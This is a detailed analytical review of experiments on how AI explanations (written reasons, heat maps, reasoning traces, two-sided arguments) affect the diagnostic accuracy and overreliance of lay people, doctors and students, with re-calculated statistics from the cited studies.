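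The extra agreement is the best-supported part of this result. Written explanations had a larger benefit and a larger harm than the bare answer, but neither difference was statistically significant on its own (p = 0.18 and p = 0.11). They were significant only when the researchers tested them together (p = 0.03). The overall advantage of 2.9 points was not significant either (p = 0.10).

Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, told MIT News that a wrong model hurts performance more than a right one helps it (Zewe, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*). The figures fit this, but as in the trial of misleading explanations with medical students, the reason may be that people had more accuracy to lose than to gain.

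Nearly all of the improvement came from harmless moles. AI help raised accuracy on these by 11 points but on melanomas by only half a point, a gain that could easily be due to chance. It therefore reduced false alarms but did not clearly help people find more melanomas.

### How accurate the AI has to be

If the effects stayed the same whatever the AI's accuracy, a, the advantage of a written explanation over the bare answer would be

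extra gain = 4.8·a − 6.5·(1 − a)

This is positive when a is above 6.5 / (4.8 + 6.5), or about 58%. The same method gives the change from people's accuracy without AI:

| AI's accuracy | Answer and confidence | Written explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −3.0 | −3.9 |
| 60% | −0.7 | −0.4 |
| 70% | +1.6 | +3.1 |
| 83% | +4.7 | +7.7 |
| 95% | +7.4 | +11.7 |

People do better with the bare answer than with a written explanation only when the AI is less than 58% accurate, and in that range both kinds of help leave them less accurate than they would be alone. By this calculation, any AI accurate enough to be worth using on this task would be more useful with a written explanation, even though the explanation makes the AI's errors harder to catch.

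But the 58% is very uncertain because it depends on two differences that could each be close to zero. The data are also compatible with an extra benefit of 2 points and an extra harm of 10, which would raise the threshold to 83%, the AI's accuracy in the experiment.

The effects may also change over time. People might trust an AI less after seeing it make many mistakes, though they may need to be told the right answers first. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026), 418 people in the UK rated 15 AI assessments of skin images, each with a heat map and a score for how reliable the prediction was. The participants never learned the true diagnoses, and their trust did not come to match the AI's performance any better as they went along. Constant effects are therefore more plausible for someone who checks a few moles than for someone who uses an AI for months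 and finds out when it was wrong.

A less accurate AI would also make different mistakes. Xu and colleagues found that their AI did poorly on atypical symptoms and unexpected image features. A weaker one would presumably also misjudge textbook cases, where people could see the error and a language model would have trouble defending it. Its wrong answers would then do less harm per image. Better language models could make wrong answers more harmful. The experiments took place in 2024, and current models may argue for a wrong diagnosis more convincingly than GPT-4V did.

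Accuracy also counts every mistake equally, but a missed melanoma is usually far worse than an unnecessary visit to a doctor. Half the images showed melanomas, a much larger share than among the moles people worry about at home. So the threshold for average accuracy doesn't show when such a tool is safe for self-diagnosis.

### How a harmless mole came to look like cancer

In one published example, the AI wrongly called a photographed dysplastic nevus, a benign but irregular-looking mole, a melanoma. GPT-4V then matched the mole's unusual features to the warning signs for melanoma, writing for instance that "the shape of one half does not match the other half".

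That statement isn't obviously false, because the mole was somewhat uneven. Xu and colleagues say that the explanations rarely contained invented signs and more often cited criteria that the image met only partly or unclearly. A lay person who looks again at the photograph will find some asymmetry and may take this as confirmation. Participants had also just learned the ABCDE rule, which the researchers had told GPT-4V to follow, so its reasons would have sounded like a correct application of the lesson.

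This differs from the wrong explanations in the architecture experiment, which taught people false facts about a style. Here the rule was right and the description roughly accurate, but the evidence was too weak to support the conclusion. Checking each reason against the picture would not have exposed the error, because people would also have needed to know how much asymmetry is normal in a harmless mole.

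Xu and colleagues suggest two reasons why text is so persuasive. It gives a complete account, while viewers have to work out for themselves what a heat map or a set of similar images means. Naming a feature, such as an irregular border, may also change how people see an ambiguous image. They did not test either idea directly, for instance by asking people to rate a mole's asymmetry before and after reading the explanation.

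Three dermatologists rated how correct and informative each explanation was, though they agreed with one another only moderately. When the AI was right but the explanation was rated poor, written explanations raised accuracy by about 11 points more than heat maps and 9 points more than similar images. This suggests, indirectly, that lay people found even weak text convincing. When the AI was wrong, highly rated written explanations lowered accuracy by 12 points more than highly rated heat maps did (p = 0.03). Specialists can therefore rate a description of a mole highly even when it supports the wrong diagnosis.

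On average, written explanations raised lay people's confidence by about two points out of 100, about the same as the AI's answer alone. But when the AI was wrong, people's confidence matched their accuracy less well with written explanations than with the other kinds of help (p < 0.001). Zewe reports that people given written explanations were more confident in their wrong answers. People who are confident in a wrong answer are less likely to seek a second opinion.

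### Did the doctors resist wrong answers?

Doctors named the right disease first in only 11.5% of cases without AI, and had it among their three diagnoses in 16.1%. All four kinds of help raised these figures a great deal. The table shows the estimated gains in percentage points:

| Kind of help | Right disease named first | Right disease among the three |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence | 25.8 | 45.0 |
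| Heat map | 21.6 | 48.8 |
| Similar images | 21.0 | 43.8 |
| Written explanation | 17.7 | 36.9 |

Written explanations had no detectable benefit over the answer alone. For the first diagnosis, the gain was 8.1 points smaller with written explanations than with the answer alone, but the interval runs from 20.7 points smaller to 4.4 points larger. Zewe's statement that clinicians did best with the answer alone holds for the first diagnosis, but they did best with heat maps when any of the three diagnoses counted.

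When the AI was wrong, the doctors' accuracy hardly changed, whichever kind of help they got. Xu and colleagues conclude that the doctors relied on their own training and resisted the errors. They propose that a doctor checks an explanation against a diagnosis already in mind, while a lay person uses it to form an opinion.

That may be true, but the doctors' accuracy can't show it, because they were rarely right to begin with. A doctor who replaces a wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis is no less accurate than before. About 77 doctors first judged the images without help, and each saw two or three wrong AI answers. If they were right 11.5% of the time on those images too, only about 20 of their first diagnoses were right, spread over four kinds of help. A better measure would be how often they adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis, whatever their first diagnosis was.

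Written explanations also didn't seem to make doctors better at using good advice. When the AI was right, doctors gained 10 points less from written explanations than from the answer alone (p = 0.11). If that difference is real, doctors may have been warier of the text in general, or they may have rejected some right answers because the reasons given were weak, as the students with the logic puzzles did.

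For doctors, written explanations looked most useful in their effect on confidence. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with written explanations and 0.08 without AI (p = 0.02 for the difference). Judging by the statistics, the researchers probably calculated this across doctors, with at most a few dozen in the group with written explanations. If so, more confident doctors tended to be more accurate, but the result doesn't show that each doctor was more confident in their right diagnoses than in their wrong ones. Doctors would need that to know when to ask for help.

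### Expertise or a different task?

The contrast between lay people and doctors could come from the task rather than from medical knowledge. Lay people chose between two options and were right most of the time on their own, while doctors could name any of hundreds of diseases and were usually wrong. The AI models and the prompts for GPT-4V also differed.

Xu and colleagues also gave the doctors' task to 320 medical students. They classed people as "deferential" if they got every image wrong that the AI got wrong. The share of deferential people was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among doctors (p = 0.04), and 7.3 percentage points lower among people who knew more about skin disease (p = 0.005). Since everyone did the same task, its difficulty can't explain these differences.

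But the measure doesn't distinguish following the AI from not knowing the answer. A doctor who is right 11.5% of the time and ignores the AI would still get all of those two or three images wrong about 74% of the time, and would then count as deferential. Students may have scored as more deferential partly because they knew less. This also weakens the study's finding that deferential people were less accurate before they saw the AI's advice (65.8% against 72.5% among lay people), because people with less skill are more likely to meet the definition, with or without AI.

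The students' results are consistent with the trial in which misleading explanations lowered medical students' diagnostic accuracy. Expertise probably offers some protection, but how much is unclear because the doctors did a different task from the lay people, who judged moles.

Explanations can help dermatologists a little. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), explanations increased dermatologists' confidence and their trust in the AI. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), an eye-tracking study of 76 dermatologists, found a balanced accuracy of 79.9% with the AI's answer alone and 82.7% with explanations as well (p = 0.013). Thirty-four dermatologists improved, but 20 did worse. The average gain of 2.8 percentage points is about the same as lay people's gain from written explanations.

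### Doctors who had something to lose

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) is a better test of whether doctors resist AI errors, because its participants usually knew the answer. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology, most of them fully trained, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. They then saw a language model's answer with links to sources such as guidelines and textbooks, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own answer.

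Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and gave up 23 right ones. How they responded when they and the AI disagreed depended heavily on the sources:

| Physician's view of the sources | Physician wrong, AI right: adopted the AI's answer | Physician right, AI wrong: gave up own answer |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the AI's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
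| None supports it | 17 of 50 (34%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

Overall, the physicians gave up a right answer in 17 of 48 cases in which the AI was wrong. They almost always resisted when they saw no support for the AI's answer, but despite their expertise, they usually gave in when a source seemed to support it.

Relying on the sources was still reasonable, because the AI was right on 93% of the questions where most physicians saw support and on 66% of the others. The study also can't show that the sources changed people's minds. Physicians decided for themselves whether a source supported the answer, and those who already found the answer convincing may have read the source more generously. No group saw the answers without sources, so the harm from adding them is unknown.

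### Seeing the AI's answer first

In Xu and colleagues' study, final accuracy was nearly the same whether people saw the AI's answer first or judged alone first. Those who saw it first started out more accurate, by 5 points among lay people and 23 among doctors, but the difference disappeared once the others had seen it too. Judging alone first ended up half a point better for lay people (interval −1.7 to 2.6) and 2 points worse for doctors (interval −9.1 to 5.0).

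The researchers nevertheless conclude that showing the AI's answer first makes people more deferential. Among lay people, the share of deferential participants was higher with AI first for all four kinds of help, by an average of 8.4 percentage points. Among doctors, the largest increase was 19 points, with written explanations. None of these differences was significant after the researchers adjusted for other factors (p = 0.07 to 0.17 for lay people and 0.15 for doctors with written explanations). Yet in the preprint's abstract, the researchers state without qualification that AI-first led to worse outcomes when the AI was wrong, and Columbia DBMI describes the doctors as noticeably more deferential. Both claims are stronger than the preprint's statistics support.

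People could defer more to the AI and still be equally accurate because most of its answers were right. The order would matter more with a less accurate AI, or where the AI's rare mistakes have very serious consequences.

Xu and colleagues recommend that doctors commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. According to Zewe, the AI could then suggest other conditions to consider. Ventura and colleagues cite earlier research in which committing to an answer first reduced overreliance, even when people also saw explanations. The apartment experiments also found that the extra harm from a visible formula disappeared when people had estimated all the prices beforehand. The dermatology results suggest that, for lay people at least, committing first reduces accuracy little or not at all, though it takes time.

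Recording one's own answer first is only a partial safeguard. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study all did this, but they still gave up 15 of 23 right answers when a source seemed to support the AI's mistake.

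## Radiology: step-by-step reasoning against a list of diagnoses

In the skin-disease experiment, written explanations gave doctors no detectable benefit over the AI's answer alone. A trial with radiologists was more encouraging. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) presented advice from OpenAI's GPT-4 in three formats, and radiologists did best with the one that set out its reasoning step by step. The researchers concluded that the reasoning had helped radiologists spot the AI's mistakes. Their figures give that conclusion little support, because radiologists who saw only a brief diagnosis rejected wrong advice about as often.

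### One patient in three formats

The 101 US radiologists had an average of nearly 14 years of medical experience. All of them saw the same 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, each with a short description of the patient and one or two CT or MRI scans. They typed a diagnosis in their own words, with no time limit. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups:

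| Format | Radiologists | Average length | AI's diagnosis right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 24 | – | – |
| Plain diagnosis | 24 | 63 words | 15 of 20 |
| Ranked list of five | 30 | 209 words | 13 of 20 (first on the list) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 23 | 189 words | 16 of 20 |

The AI's accuracy differs because the researchers prompted GPT-4 separately for each format and kept whatever it produced, including its errors.

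In one case, a 59-year-old woman had pain and inflammation in an eye that had been blind for years. Scans showed a mass in the eye socket, many more in the liver, swollen lymph nodes and damage to the spine. Surgeons removed the eye to relieve her symptoms and obtain tissue. She had uveal melanoma, a cancer that starts inside the eye.

- The plain diagnosis was metastatic cancer, probably from the right eye and possibly from a melanoma there. It took three sentences.
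- The list put metastatic carcinoma first, followed by lymphoma, an inflammatory disease of the eye socket, sarcoma and sarcoidosis. Each had a sentence or two on how well it fitted. Melanoma was not on the list.
- The step-by-step version named metastatic melanoma of the eye, then gave six numbered-style points about the symptoms, the scans, the spread of the disease and the history of blindness.

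Even the plain diagnosis contained some reasoning, so the trial partly compares short explanations with long ones. The researchers call the third format "chain-of-thought", but in this example the answer came first and the reasons followed, which makes it a written explanation rather than a reasoning trace. Its reasons were also weaker than they looked, because a point headed "Pathological Confirmation" cited the removal of the eye but gave no laboratory result.

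### The gain in accuracy

These are the differences in diagnostic accuracy, in percentage points:

| Comparison | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning instead of no AI | +12.2 | 5.3 to 19.2 |
| Plain diagnosis instead of no AI | +5.0 | −1.8 to 11.8 |
| Ranked list instead of no AI | +2.5 | −4.0 to 9.0 |
| Step-by-step reasoning instead of plain diagnosis | +7.2 | 0.3 to 14.2 |
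| Step-by-step reasoning instead of ranked list | +9.7 | 3.2 to 16.3 |

The advantage over no AI is fairly solid. The advantage over the plain diagnosis is only just significant (p = 0.040) and comes from comparing two groups of about two dozen people. Participants didn't first diagnose a set of cases without AI, so one group may have contained better radiologists. Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully rule this out.

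The list and the step-by-step reasoning were about equally long, which makes information overload an unlikely reason for the difference between them.

The journal version dates the trial to November and December 2025. This is probably a mistake, because *The Effect of Medical Explanations From Large Language Models on Diagnostic Decisions* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2025) had already reported the same number of assessments and the same main results in March of that year.

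### Did the reasoning help radiologists catch errors?

LMU Munich's *Medical diagnoses* (2026), a press release from the lead researchers' university, says step-by-step explanations made physicians "more likely to recognize errors". Stefan Feuerriegel, one of the researchers, adds there that a good AI answer is "not just correct, but verifiable". This is close to Fok and Weld's argument that explanations help when they let people check the answer.

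To test the claim, one has to look at how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the AI. For the list, the table counts only the AI's first choice:

| AI's diagnosis and explanation | Plain diagnosis | Ranked list | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis, correct explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Right diagnosis, incorrect explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Wrong diagnosis, correct explanation | 25.0% | 63.3% | – |
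| Wrong diagnosis, incorrect explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis about as often when it came with wrong step-by-step reasoning (30.4%) as when it came with no explanation (30.6%). The reasoning looks very good compared with the list of diagnoses, but the list may itself have done harm, so showing that reasoning exposes errors requires a comparison with the plain diagnosis.

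The counts for these two formats can be calculated from the percentages and group sizes. With step-by-step reasoning, radiologists followed 340 of 368 right diagnoses (92%) and 28 of 92 wrong ones (30%). With the plain diagnosis, they followed 320 of 360 right ones (89%) and 34 of 120 wrong ones (28%). Discrimination, the difference between the two rates, was therefore 0.62 with the reasoning and 0.61 without it.

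Radiologists followed the AI's correct diagnoses slightly more often when the step-by-step explanation was incorrect (94.0%) than when it was correct (90.8%). If they had been checking the steps, incorrect reasoning should have made them more doubtful. Spitzer and colleagues observe that the correctness of the explanation had little effect. A radiologist who recognises the disease on the scan may agree with the AI without reading its reasons closely.

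Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning rejected about 70% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, but they must have replaced more than half of those they rejected with another wrong answer. The AI alone was right in 80% of cases and was more accurate than any group of radiologists, so this group must have scored below 80%. They followed right advice in 340 of the 460 cases (73.9%), which leaves at most about six percentage points for right diagnoses in the 20% of cases the AI got wrong.

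### A better format or a better AI?

The same counts show where the 7.2-point advantage over the plain diagnosis came from. These are the right diagnoses that radiologists shared with the AI, as a percentage of all cases:

step-by-step reasoning: 340 / 460 = 73.9%

plain diagnosis: 320 / 480 = 66.7%

The gap of 7.2 points accounts for the entire advantage, so correct diagnoses on cases where the AI was wrong must have added about the same amount in both groups. Most of the gap arose because the AI was right about 16 cases in one group and 15 in the other. If the AI had been right equally often in both groups, following 92% of its right answers instead of 89% would have added less than three points.

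Spitzer and colleagues deliberately let the AI's accuracy vary, because in practice a different prompt changes the answer as well as the explanation. The combined effect of these changes helps a hospital decide how to prompt a model, but it is much weaker evidence of how explanations alone affect people.

The researchers did try to separate the two. They looked at only those cases in which the AI's diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format. The percentages fit eight cases:

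| Format | Accuracy on these cases |
|---|---|
| No AI | 77.6% |
| Plain diagnosis | 89.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 94.0% |
| Ranked list | 95.8% |

Step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage here, and the list did slightly better. Spitzer and colleagues reply that this comparison leaves out the cases on which AI support made the most difference. They are right that this limits its power to detect a benefit. But scores this high also mean the AI was almost certainly right about all eight cases, so these cases can't show whether any format helps people notice AI errors.

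Their main reply is a statistical model that uses all the cases and adjusts for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were correct. In that model, step-by-step reasoning multiplied the odds of a right diagnosis by about 1.7 compared with the plain diagnosis (p = 0.016) and by about 2.8 compared with the list (p < 0.001). The first figure is a smaller improvement than it sounds, since going from 89% to 92% multiplies the odds by about 1.5. The adjustment suggests that the format had some benefit beyond the AI's higher accuracy, but that benefit could have come just from radiologists accepting more of the AI's correct diagnoses.

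The results are less clear after other adjustments. When the researchers adjusted for differences in experience, IT skills and similar traits, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning over no AI grew to 15.1 points. The paper gives the same adjusted figure (7.0 points, p = 0.081) for two different comparisons between formats, so the adjusted advantage over the plain diagnosis is unclear. Adjusting for decision time and text length reduced that advantage to 2.5 points, with no significance test. This adjustment may be too strict, since length is part of what makes an explanation step by step.

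### Why a list may mislead

When the list's first choice was wrong, radiologists followed it 63% to 80% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that naming five diagnoses makes the list seem complete even when it isn't. A doctor may then choose among the five and stop considering other diagnoses, even if none of the five fits well.

The idea comes from an experiment on cars that won't start, which Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein describe in *Facts vs. Fears* (1980). They showed students a diagram of possible causes and asked what share of failures each one accounted for. Some students saw six causes and a category for "all other problems", while others saw only three causes and the same category. Students with the full diagram assigned 7.8% of failures to "other". In one of the shortened versions, that share should have risen to 46.8% to cover the missing causes, but it only doubled.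 Professional mechanics with about 15 years of experience were almost as insensitive to the missing causes.

GPT-4's list in the melanoma case had no "other" category. The radiologists could type any diagnosis, but the screen showed no reminder that the answer might not be on the list.

The illusion of completeness can explain only some of the errors, though. The AI's first choice was wrong in seven cases. In four of these, the right diagnosis was missing from the list, but in the other three it was second, so a radiologist who treated the list as complete could still have picked it. Staying with the first choice in those three cases would be a different mistake, and the text may have encouraged it. In the melanoma example, the notes on the four alternatives mostly explained why they were less likely than metastatic carcinoma, so a reader could easily feel that someone had already compared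 the options and settled the matter.

The 80% may also overstate the list's influence, because some of the agreement could be coincidence. The AI made different errors in different formats, and some, such as "metastatic cancer" in the melanoma case, are easy for a doctor to make alone.

An earlier randomised study, *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians* (2021), avoids part of this problem because it compares the same cases with and without a list:

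| | With the AI's list | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis on the list | 84.1% | 72.7% |
| Right diagnosis missing from the list | 30.7% | 38.6% |
| All cases | 57.4% | 56.3% |

Physicians with the list did better when it contained the right diagnosis and worse when it didn't, as one would expect if a list narrows the search, but neither difference was significant (p = 0.10 and p = 0.34). Half of the lists lacked the right diagnosis, which helps explain why the overall effect was close to zero.

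### Chest X-rays: text, heat maps or both

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) kept AI accuracy equal by using the same image classifier in every condition. The 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays, but most were not radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays, 20 in each of four conditions: the AI's answer alone, with a heat map, with a written explanation, or with both. The researchers told them that each condition used a different AI, so that their opinion of one format would not carry over to the next.

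For every X-ray, the AI named one finding, such as pneumonia, and was right 70% of the time. Participants said whether the finding was definitely present, maybe present or not present. The best fifth received double pay.

Three experienced radiologists had rated how accurate each explanation was on a seven-point scale. They judged whether it was medically correct, not whether it was faithful to how the AI worked. An explanation can score well on this scale even when the AI's answer is wrong, for example by describing a real shadow that has another cause. Kayser and colleagues divided the explanations at the median score and gave each combination a name:

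| | AI wrong | AI right |
|---|---|---|
| Less accurate explanation | "Revealing": a poor explanation exposes a wrong answer | "Confusing": a poor explanation casts doubt on a right answer |
| More accurate explanation | "Misleading": a good explanation supports a wrong answer | "Convincing": a good explanation supports a right answer |

Across all the X-rays, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. But when the AI was wrong, people with written explanations were 7.3 percentage points less accurate than people with both formats, and 6.2 points less accurate than people with heat maps (both p < 0.05). When the AI was wrong but the written explanation was among the more accurate ones, people were about 10 points more likely to agree with the AI than with no explanation.

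The text also made people more likely to accept right answers that came with poor reasons. In these "confusing" cases, they were 6.6 points more accurate with text than with heat maps. Overall, they agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time when it gave a written explanation, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions. As with the lay people who judged moles, the text seems to have persuaded people more than it informed them.

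Heat maps helped people more to tell right answers from wrong ones, but only when the quality of the map matched the quality of the answer. When it did not, in the "confusing" and "misleading" cases, heat maps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points compared with no explanation (p < 0.05). Showing text and heat maps together lowered it by 3.9 points, which was not quite significant (p = 0.06). When explanation and answer matched, accuracy was highest with both formats together, 7.1 points above text alone and 4.5 above heat maps alone. The paper reports their advantage over no explanation as 4.3 points in one place and 6.3 in another.

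Kayser and colleagues made many such comparisons, and some were no longer significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. The benefit of combining both formats in the matching cases remained significant, but it is hard to use in practice because a clinician doesn't know which of the four combinations is on the screen.

Adding a heat map to the text explanation did not appear to overload people, though. They caught more of the AI's errors and took hardly any longer, at 43.1 seconds per X-ray with both explanations, compared with 42.8 with text alone, 39.6 with a heat map alone and 36.0 with no explanation. A heat map in an implausible place may have given them a reason to doubt a fluent paragraph. That is easier than recognising a biased model from its heat maps, because people only had to notice that the map highlighted the wrong part of the lung.

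Participants did not prefer the formats that helped them most. They gave written explanations the best average rank and heat maps the worst. They also thought the AI with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although both used the same classifier.

Healthcare in Europe's *Too much trust in AI?* describes a study in which radiologists and other physicians appeared to rely too much on an AI when it pointed to a specific area of an X-ray.

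### When the reasons get better

Current models write more convincing reasons than the small model that Kayser and colleagues trained on radiology reports. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes an August 2026 study in which Jiyoung Song and colleagues had ten readers judge 100 chest scans with help from language models. In one setup, GPT-5 worked from radiologists' written descriptions of the images and was right 76% of the time. In the other, the older GPT-4o worked from the images themselves and was right 27% of the time.

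Higher-quality rationales made readers less likely to reject a correct suggestion (odds ratio 0.79) but more likely to accept a wrong one (odds ratio 1.71). In one case, a patient had a solitary fibrous tumour of the lung's lining, and the AI wrongly suggested synovial sarcoma, a type of cancer. Its rationale scored four out of five for quality, and four of the five readers accepted the wrong diagnosis.

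Readers with more expertise were less likely to accept wrong suggestions (odds ratio 0.54). Expertise may partly explain why the radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' study rejected about 70% of the wrong diagnoses that came with step-by-step reasoning. They rejected about as many when the AI gave almost no reasoning.

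## Exam problems: reasoning traces and arguments on both sides

Radiologists who read an AI's step-by-step reasoning could compare it with the scan and with what they already knew. But many people ask a language model a question because they can't work out the answer themselves. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested what explanations do for such people. One of the explanations was the full reasoning trace, whose effect on users the paper describes as largely unstudied. Its figures suggest that the traces persuaded people and also informed them to some extent, although it concludes that traces are "persuasive but not informative".

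### Problems the participants could not solve

The problems, in mathematics, physics and chemistry, came from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. Palod and colleagues chose high-school graduates, who took part online, because they should be able to follow an argument about an integral but not produce one. Someone who can solve a problem doesn't need an explanation and may ignore it, which would hide any difference between explanations. Someone with no scientific background would find every explanation equally hard to understand.

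Each person saw eight answers from DeepSeek R1, a model whose traces are open to researchers. Four answers were right and four were wrong. Participants said whether each answer was correct and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions:

- the answer only
- the answer with R1's full reasoning trace
- the answer with a short summary of the trace, which is closer to what OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show their users
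- the answer with an argument that it is correct, which another model, DeepSeek V3, wrote afterwards
- the answer with V3's arguments for and against it

In one problem, participants saw the integral of x² cos x / (1 + eˣ) from −π/2 to π/2. R1 correctly chose π²/4 − 2. In its trace, R1 used a symmetry to remove the exponential and twice went back to check whether the rule applied. V3 argued against the answer by listing mistakes that would have led to a different one, such as getting −1 instead of 1 in one step. R1 had not made that mistake, and because its answer was right, any objection to it had to be either hypothetical, like this one, or false.

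### False trust

Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of the answers people judged correct that were actually wrong:

false trust = wrong answers judged correct / all answers judged correct

| What people saw | Answers judged correct | False trust |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 57.3% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 64.5% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 58.5% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 66.0% | 43.9% |
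| Arguments for and against | 57.3% | 40.9% |

False trust was lower with every kind of explanation than with the answer alone. But Palod and colleagues write in their introduction that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments significantly increased false trust. They attribute the high false trust with the answer alone to the participants' limited knowledge.

False trust is also hard to interpret because it depends heavily on the AI's accuracy. Someone who accepts every answer has a false trust of 50% when half the answers are wrong, and 10% when a tenth are. False trust also falls when people accept more right answers, even if they catch no more errors.

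### Did the traces only persuade?

A second set of results treats each judgement as a test of whether people can recognise a right answer. Precision is the share of accepted answers that were right, so it is false trust turned round (small differences suggest that the tables include slightly different numbers of people). Recall is the share of right answers that people accepted. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, these results also give the share of wrong answers accepted, w:

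accuracy = (recall + 1 − w) / 2

w = 1 + recall − 2 × accuracy

For people who saw only the answer, w is 1 + 0.609 − 2 × 0.538, or about 53%. The last two columns come from this calculation:

| What people saw | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 53.3% | 60.9% | 53.8% | 53% | 0.08 |
| Reasoning trace | 57.9% | 76.0% | 60.4% | 55% | 0.21 |
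| Summary of the trace | 55.4% | 64.6% | 56.2% | 52% | 0.12 |
| Argument for the answer | 56.2% | 75.0% | 58.3% | 58% | 0.17 |
| Arguments for and against | 59.1% | 67.7% | 60.4% | 47% | 0.21 |

Traces raised acceptance of right answers by 15 percentage points and of wrong answers by only two. If the traces had persuaded people without informing them, both figures should have risen by similar amounts. Palod and colleagues also directly report the share of wrong answers that people accepted, which was nearly the same with traces (54.0%) as with the answer alone (54.2%).

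People were just as accurate with traces as with two-sided arguments, although the researchers describe the two-sided arguments as the only explanation that made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Summaries also raised acceptance of right answers and slightly lowered acceptance of wrong ones. The main difference is that people accepted fewer answers, both right and wrong, with two-sided arguments than with traces. Traces score higher on F1, which weights precision and recall equally (0.658 against 0.631), while two-sided arguments score higher on a version that gives precision more weight (0.606 against 0.589).

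The result also depends on how accurate the AI is. If acceptance rates stayed the same and the AI were right 90% of the time, people shown reasoning traces would judge 73% of its answers correctly and people shown two-sided arguments 66%, compared with 90% for someone who accepted every answer.

The sample is small, with about 95 right and 95 wrong answers per condition, judging by the percentages. If every judgement were independent, the 15-point rise in right answers accepted with traces would have a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 28 points. The roughly 6-point drop in wrong answers accepted with two-sided arguments would have an interval from a drop of 21 points to a rise of 8. The real intervals are probably wider, because each person contributed eight judgements. The study is therefore too small to show that two-sided arguments help people catch errors or that traces inform them.

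The traces were very long, but people who read them were as accurate as the other participants, so there is no clear sign of information overload. However, the researchers did not measure mental effort.

### Helpfulness and familiarity

After each judgement, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided arguments, 72.4% of the two-sided ones, 64.0% of the summaries and 56.5% of the traces. A different model wrote the one-sided arguments after seeing only the problem and R1's answer, so they could not have described how R1 reached that answer. These ratings therefore measure how plausible the explanations seemed.

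When people called a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time and judged 55.8% of answers correctly. When they called it unhelpful, they accepted the answer 35.6% of the time and judged 66.7% correctly. Palod and colleagues infer that more convincing explanations make people worse at catching errors. But people rated the explanation after judging the answer, and someone who had just decided an answer was wrong would have had little reason to call its explanation helpful.

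Before seeing each answer, participants also said whether they could solve the problem. The table shows how often they then judged the AI's answer correctly:

| What people saw | Knew the answer | Might solve it with more time | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
| Reasoning trace | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
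| Argument for the answer | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| Arguments for and against | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |

People who knew the answer did best with no explanation, though these groups are small. Everyone else did slightly worse than chance without an explanation, and traces raised their accuracy by 12 to 14 points, further evidence that traces carry some information. Palod and colleagues recommend two-sided arguments for people who are unsure of a problem. The results in the middle column fit that recommendation, but among people who could not solve the problem at all, traces had both the highest accuracy and the lowest false trust.

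It is unclear what such people could have learned from a trace. Traces that led to wrong answers may have contained more backtracking, or ended in a result that matched none of the answer options. Nobody has checked whether participants used such cues.

### Two-sided arguments in fact-checking

An earlier study, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), also tested arguments on both sides. In it, 80 people in five groups of 16 judged whether difficult claims were true, such as a claim about how many moons Neptune has. One group saw an explanation by GPT-3.5, another saw ten passages from Wikipedia, a third saw GPT-3.5's arguments on both sides, and a fourth saw both the passages and the explanation.

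People without help were right 59% of the time. The explanation raised this to 74% and the passages to 73%, but people with the explanation took one minute per claim instead of two and a half. The averages hide a large difference between claims that GPT-3.5 got right and claims it got wrong:

| What people saw | Accuracy, AI right | Accuracy, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 61% | 49% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
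| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Arguments on both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

Replacing the explanation with two-sided arguments improved accuracy by 21 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 14 when the AI was right. Both differences were significant. As with the skin images, the overall effect depends on the AI's accuracy, and here two-sided arguments would help only if the AI were right less than 60% of the time. GPT-3.5 was right about 78% of the claims, so the two-sided arguments lowered overall accuracy by about six points. For the exam problems, the threshold is about 61%, and Palod and colleagues made the AI right only half the time, so two-sided arguments should do well there.

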